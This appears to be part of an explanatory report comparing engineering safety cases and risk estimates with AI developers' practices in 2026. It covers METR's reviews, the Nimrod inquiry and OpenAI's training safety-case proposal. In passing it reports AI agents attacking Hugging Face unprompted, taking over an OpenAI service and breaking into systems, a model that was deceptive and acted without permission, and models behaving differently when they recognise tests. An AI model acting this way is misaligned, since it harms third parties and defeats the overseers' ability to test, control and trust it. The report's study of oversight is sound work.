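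### Who checked the ratings

The most detailed outside criticism of a risk rating came before any of these incidents. In one section of its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In May, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reviewed that section and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating. METR had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and how Anthropic had interpreted its results.

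According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its risk rating mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Researchers who use a model every day are well placed to judge whether it could replace them, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their employer's model. METR's criticism does not show that the risk was higher than Anthropic said.

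METR's later findings suggest the rating may have been right anyway. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR tested the model for ten working days and studied its scores on 212 benchmarks. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had earlier overestimated how much an AI model increased their productivity. If so, self-reports like those in the February survey may exaggerate what a model can do, which would make the rating too cautious.

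For this check, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, much as nuclear regulators rely on manufacturers' analyses. It also said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside organisations, which were able to establish what had gone wrong. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for a separate report.

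METR had also reviewed Anthropic's misalignment assessment in 2025. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report, which raised the misalignment rating, but according to thezvi it had not done so.

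## Which engineering lessons apply to AI developers

NASA, BP, Boeing and others underestimated risks when they judged their own products, gained from a low estimate, had a short operating record or mistook near misses for successes. AI developers are in much the same position, so by analogy their safety assurances are probably too optimistic as well. The strength of this argument depends on how well each circumstance fits AI developers and how much AI models differ from rockets and reactors.

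### How closely the circumstances match

Anthropic runs most of its safety tests itself, and OpenAI's own managers decide whether its models are safe enough to train and release. Boeing also judged its own product when it assumed that pilots would react to a software fault within four seconds. The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems better than anyone else, and their estimates do not always understate the risk. The Reactor Safety Study found a higher risk than its sponsors had hoped for, and METR suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an AI model helped them. However, self-assessment does make mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

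BP's decisions to save time or money contributed to the blowout at the Macondo well. OpenAI has also described commercial pressure, saying in late 2026 that pausing the training of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A developer may still hold back a model despite this pressure. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a news report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers would have noticed those faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the release, but a company would get much less warning from its sales about a small chance of catastrophe.

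The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and an AI model may also have a short record, because its developer may replace it within weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI then paused access to it. People use AI models far more often than NASA launched Shuttles, which gives developers more data but also creates more chances for failure. If a model handles ten million requests in a day without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the risk per request probably below 3 in 10 million, but a risk at that limit would still mean about three serious failures the next day. The bound also applies only to similar requests, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a new model or a more dangerous task.

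The evidence on how AI developers respond to near misses is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its services, much as NASA kept flying with eroded O-rings. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI tightened its rules and Anthropic raised its risk rating, so neither treated the attack as a success. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public by then, so these responses are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a near miss known only to its own staff.

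### Where AI models differ from other machines

AI developers seldom state failure probabilities, which makes the comparison with NASA's 1 in 100,000 weaker and the comparison with BP's "unlikely" stronger.

A model also has no equivalent of pumps or valves with known failure rates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers do not assemble a model from parts they designed and understand. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, so the developer has no full blueprint of how the model works. An analyst drawing a fault tree for a model's behaviour would therefore have few known component failures to build it from.

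This objection does not apply to the equipment and people around the model. Sandboxes, filters and on-call staff can fail in ways that analysts can list and count, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats. But their failure rates may not stay constant, because an agent can search for the weakest safeguard. Cybersecurity analysts have the same difficulty with human attackers, who adapt to new defences and quickly make old data obsolete.

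Unlike valves, models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the developer would see about one failure instead of ten and underestimate the risk tenfold. Running a million tests would not correct the error. This difference makes reassuring test results less trustworthy and strengthens the case for caution.

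However, the analogy with engineering cannot supply a replacement estimate of AI risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that high estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are no better grounded than low ones. Engineers have also overestimated risk. General Electric, for example, put the chance of a successful moon landing below 5%. A regulator can reject an unsupported "very low" estimate without believing any particular higher number, but would need at least a rough estimate to decide how much a precaution is worth.

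### How to build a safety case

One remedy that AI developers have borrowed from engineering is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts and sketch an example for an AI model:

| Part | What it sets out | Example |
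|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its users and its safeguards | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags misuse |
| Objective | How safe is safe enough | The chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million per year |
| Argument | Why the system meets the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
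| Evidence | Support for each step | Tests of dangerous capabilities, reports from outside testers, forecasts of later improvements |

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The American nuclear regulator did the opposite when it reviewed the AP1000 reactor's building.

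Buhl and colleagues offer the objective only as an illustration, but a developer would need a very strong argument to show that a model meets it. By the rule of three, confirming from experience alone that the risk of mass deaths is at most 1 in 10 million per year would take 30 million years without such an event. The evidence in the table is about what the model can do, so the developer also has to show that a model below a certain level of ability is that unlikely to cause mass deaths.

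### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. A safety case for the Nimrod had been completed the year before.

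*The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed the safety case for missing the danger. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, the manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified.

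The analysts had listed the hazard but not properly assessed it, which is a different mistake from leaving a branch out of a fault tree. The inquiry concluded that careful work would have prevented the loss. It made that judgment in hindsight, but anyone who checked the list could have seen that an entry about fire was unfinished.

The review traced the poor work to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. That record was a poor guide to the aircraft's safety by 2006, when the fleet was ageing, flying more demanding missions and using a refuelling system added after the original design. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but people who are already sure of the answer can easily treat such work as a formality.

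In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had played no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He found that military safety cases in general were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that an aircraft was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to check whether staff had followed the process, without asking whether the argument was any good.

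Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", written by the armed services with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The British military kept using safety cases, and its manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on the mistakes he described.

The Nimrod Review's advice to write the safety case in-house only partly applies to AI. The air force used the Nimrod, and its own crews were at risk if the case was wrong. An AI company is the manufacturer as well as an operator, and it profits from selling the model. Its staff should help write the case because they know how people use the model, but their involvement makes outside challenge more important.

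### How confident can a reader be?

A safety case usually ends with a yes-or-no claim, such as that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how sure a reader could be of such a claim, separating the claim from confidence in it. For example, a forecaster may claim that it will be sunny, and confidence in that claim may come from a record of such forecasts being right 95% of the time.

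They examined part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance that all seven are true is *p*⁷. To reach 95% overall, the reader has to be about 99.3% sure of each one. The problem grows quickly with a longer argument:

| Confidence in each component | Seven components | Fifty components |
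|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 8% |
| 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 70% |

People who say they are 99% sure are often wrong far more than 1% of the time, so few readers could justify the figures in the bottom row. Several arguments for the same claim would help, as long as they did not share a mistake.

Even 95% confidence in a safety case would be too little to meet an objective as strict as a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 when the safety case is wrong, a 5% chance of error alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the objective.

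Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of experts to assign the probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is harder with human judgments. But a group of models may repeat the same error, so a reproducible estimate could still be inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish, and thought the search for doubts was useful even when the final number was not. They recommended including people from outside the company in that search.

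### Arguments from testing and arguments from design

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most AI safety cases focus on release, when the developer argues that tests have found no unacceptable danger. In aviation, engineers have to show that the aircraft passed its final tests and also how their decisions throughout design and production made it safe.

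Hazard tracking would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. In one example, a model may learn about weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all of that information, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards and records the risk that remains. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk. This would make it harder for a hazard to remain unresolved without anyone noticing. But two of the precautions in the example depend on training the model to refuse, and the same trick might defeat both.

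British safety law also requires an operator to reduce a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this test would help with catastrophic AI risks, where the possible harm is so great that even a negligible chance of it can seem unacceptable. A developer could release a model once further precautions were no longer worth their cost. But if someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny reduction in its chance would justify any cost, and a developer could never satisfy the test.

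Their criticism of AI safety cases is convincing, but the older method has limited evidence to support it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins wrote that there was little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, and Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, though practitioners have an interest in thinking so.

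The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook other evidence. She recommends that the people writing a safety case try to show that the system is unsafe. Anyone who took that approach with the Nimrod would have had good reason to start with its open hazards.

### Calculated risks and fixed requirements

Touzet and colleagues think safety cases need a separate risk model, because even a convincing argument need not cover every route to harm. They compared how five industries combine calculated probabilities with requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger seems:

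| Industry | Use of estimated risk | Example of a fixed requirement or test |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequency of core damage, chance of a radiation release | Emergency cooling must work after a major pipe break, even if a safety system also fails |
| Aviation | Likelihood and severity of each hazard | An aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
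| Cybersecurity | Expected financial loss | Severity scores for known weaknesses |
| Finance | Value-at-risk and expected shortfall | Banks must undergo stress tests |
| Submarines | Mainly new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Engineers must produce verified evidence that the hull is watertight |

The US Navy's submarine programme does not accept probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. For AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend combining PRAs with guarantees about how a model will behave, but they admit that nobody can yet give such guarantees.

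Fixed requirements are more practical for a model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. An inspector can check compliance with this rule more easily than a claim that a model is unlikely to misuse a connection. The rule still depends on the barriers working, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break through them.

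Several researchers have tried to adapt PRA. Touzet and colleagues describe a method in which Wisakanto and others list a system's abilities and trace how each could lead to harm. For misuse, Wisakanto's team multiplies the probability that the model has a dangerous ability, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If each is 10%, the result is 1 in 1,000. If each could be three times higher or lower, the result could range from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The team uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities because there is little past data on such events. The attack on Hugging Face would need a different calculation, since nobody had told the agents to attack it.

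The researcher Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and asked them how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. This method turns a test score into a probability, which developers rarely do. Its accuracy depends on how well calibrated the experts are.

Touzet and colleagues also reproduce a risk analysis scale by Paté-Cornell, who studied the Shuttle's tiles. At level 0, analysts only identify a hazard. At level 3, they give a best estimate of the risk, so a rating of "low" with no number does not reach this level. At level 5, they show how likely each amount of harm is and how much the experts disagree.

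### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, and OpenAI had found that it could encourage agents to break into systems. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

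The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues, because it covers training as well as release. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document should explain how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague who did not help write the document then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run.

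The dissenting report addresses Leveson's worry about one-sided evidence. The vetoes would make it easier for a worried executive to stop training, but all the executives work for the same company and may rely on the same information. NASA also had several levels of review before Challenger, but the reviewers repeated the project engineers' conclusions.

Other parts of the proposal match the failures of 2026 more closely. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermined the safety case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. Staff would keep records that nobody could alter and publish their findings after serious incidents. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but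 thought carrying it out fully would be a great improvement.

### Outside checks

Three kinds of outside check could test a developer's claims. Auditors review its case and evidence, embedded evaluators work inside the company while it develops a model, and regulators or other companies learn what went wrong from incident reports.

| Check | Cause of failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
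| Outside auditors | A company's optimism about its own product | They may see only what the company gives them |
| Embedded evaluators | Warnings that do not reach the people in charge | They may come to share the staff's assumptions |
| Incident reporting | Near misses that people treat as successes | It omits incidents that nobody notices |

The Nimrod shows that appointing an outsider is not enough, since its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A British rail inquiry that Haddon-Cave cites heard a similar complaint, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. OpenAI's proposal would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case's contents, which would be an improvement if they could also choose what to examine.

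Embedded evaluators could have made the most difference at OpenAI in June and July 2026, when some staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its importance. An auditor who arrived at the end of training would have been too late. The evaluators would need the right to report outside the normal chain of command, or their warnings could get lost in the same way. The Chinese news site that published 卜's article also reported in September that OpenAI would let outside organizations evaluate safety during training and development.

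Incident reporting would help other developers as well as the one that had the incident. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and only then did Anthropic find three break-ins by its models. Regular reports could also provide the failure rates that a probabilistic risk assessment for AI lacks. But regulators should not treat more reports as proof that a company is more dangerous, or companies will have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

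The main case for common rules is that none of these checks removes the commercial reward for taking fewer precautions. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common rules could reduce the disadvantage of being careful, though a body run by the companies might choose standards they already meet.

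Later in 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed an agreed threshold, but it did not settle how to enforce this. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders could not verify the perplexity figures it published because they came from its internal code.
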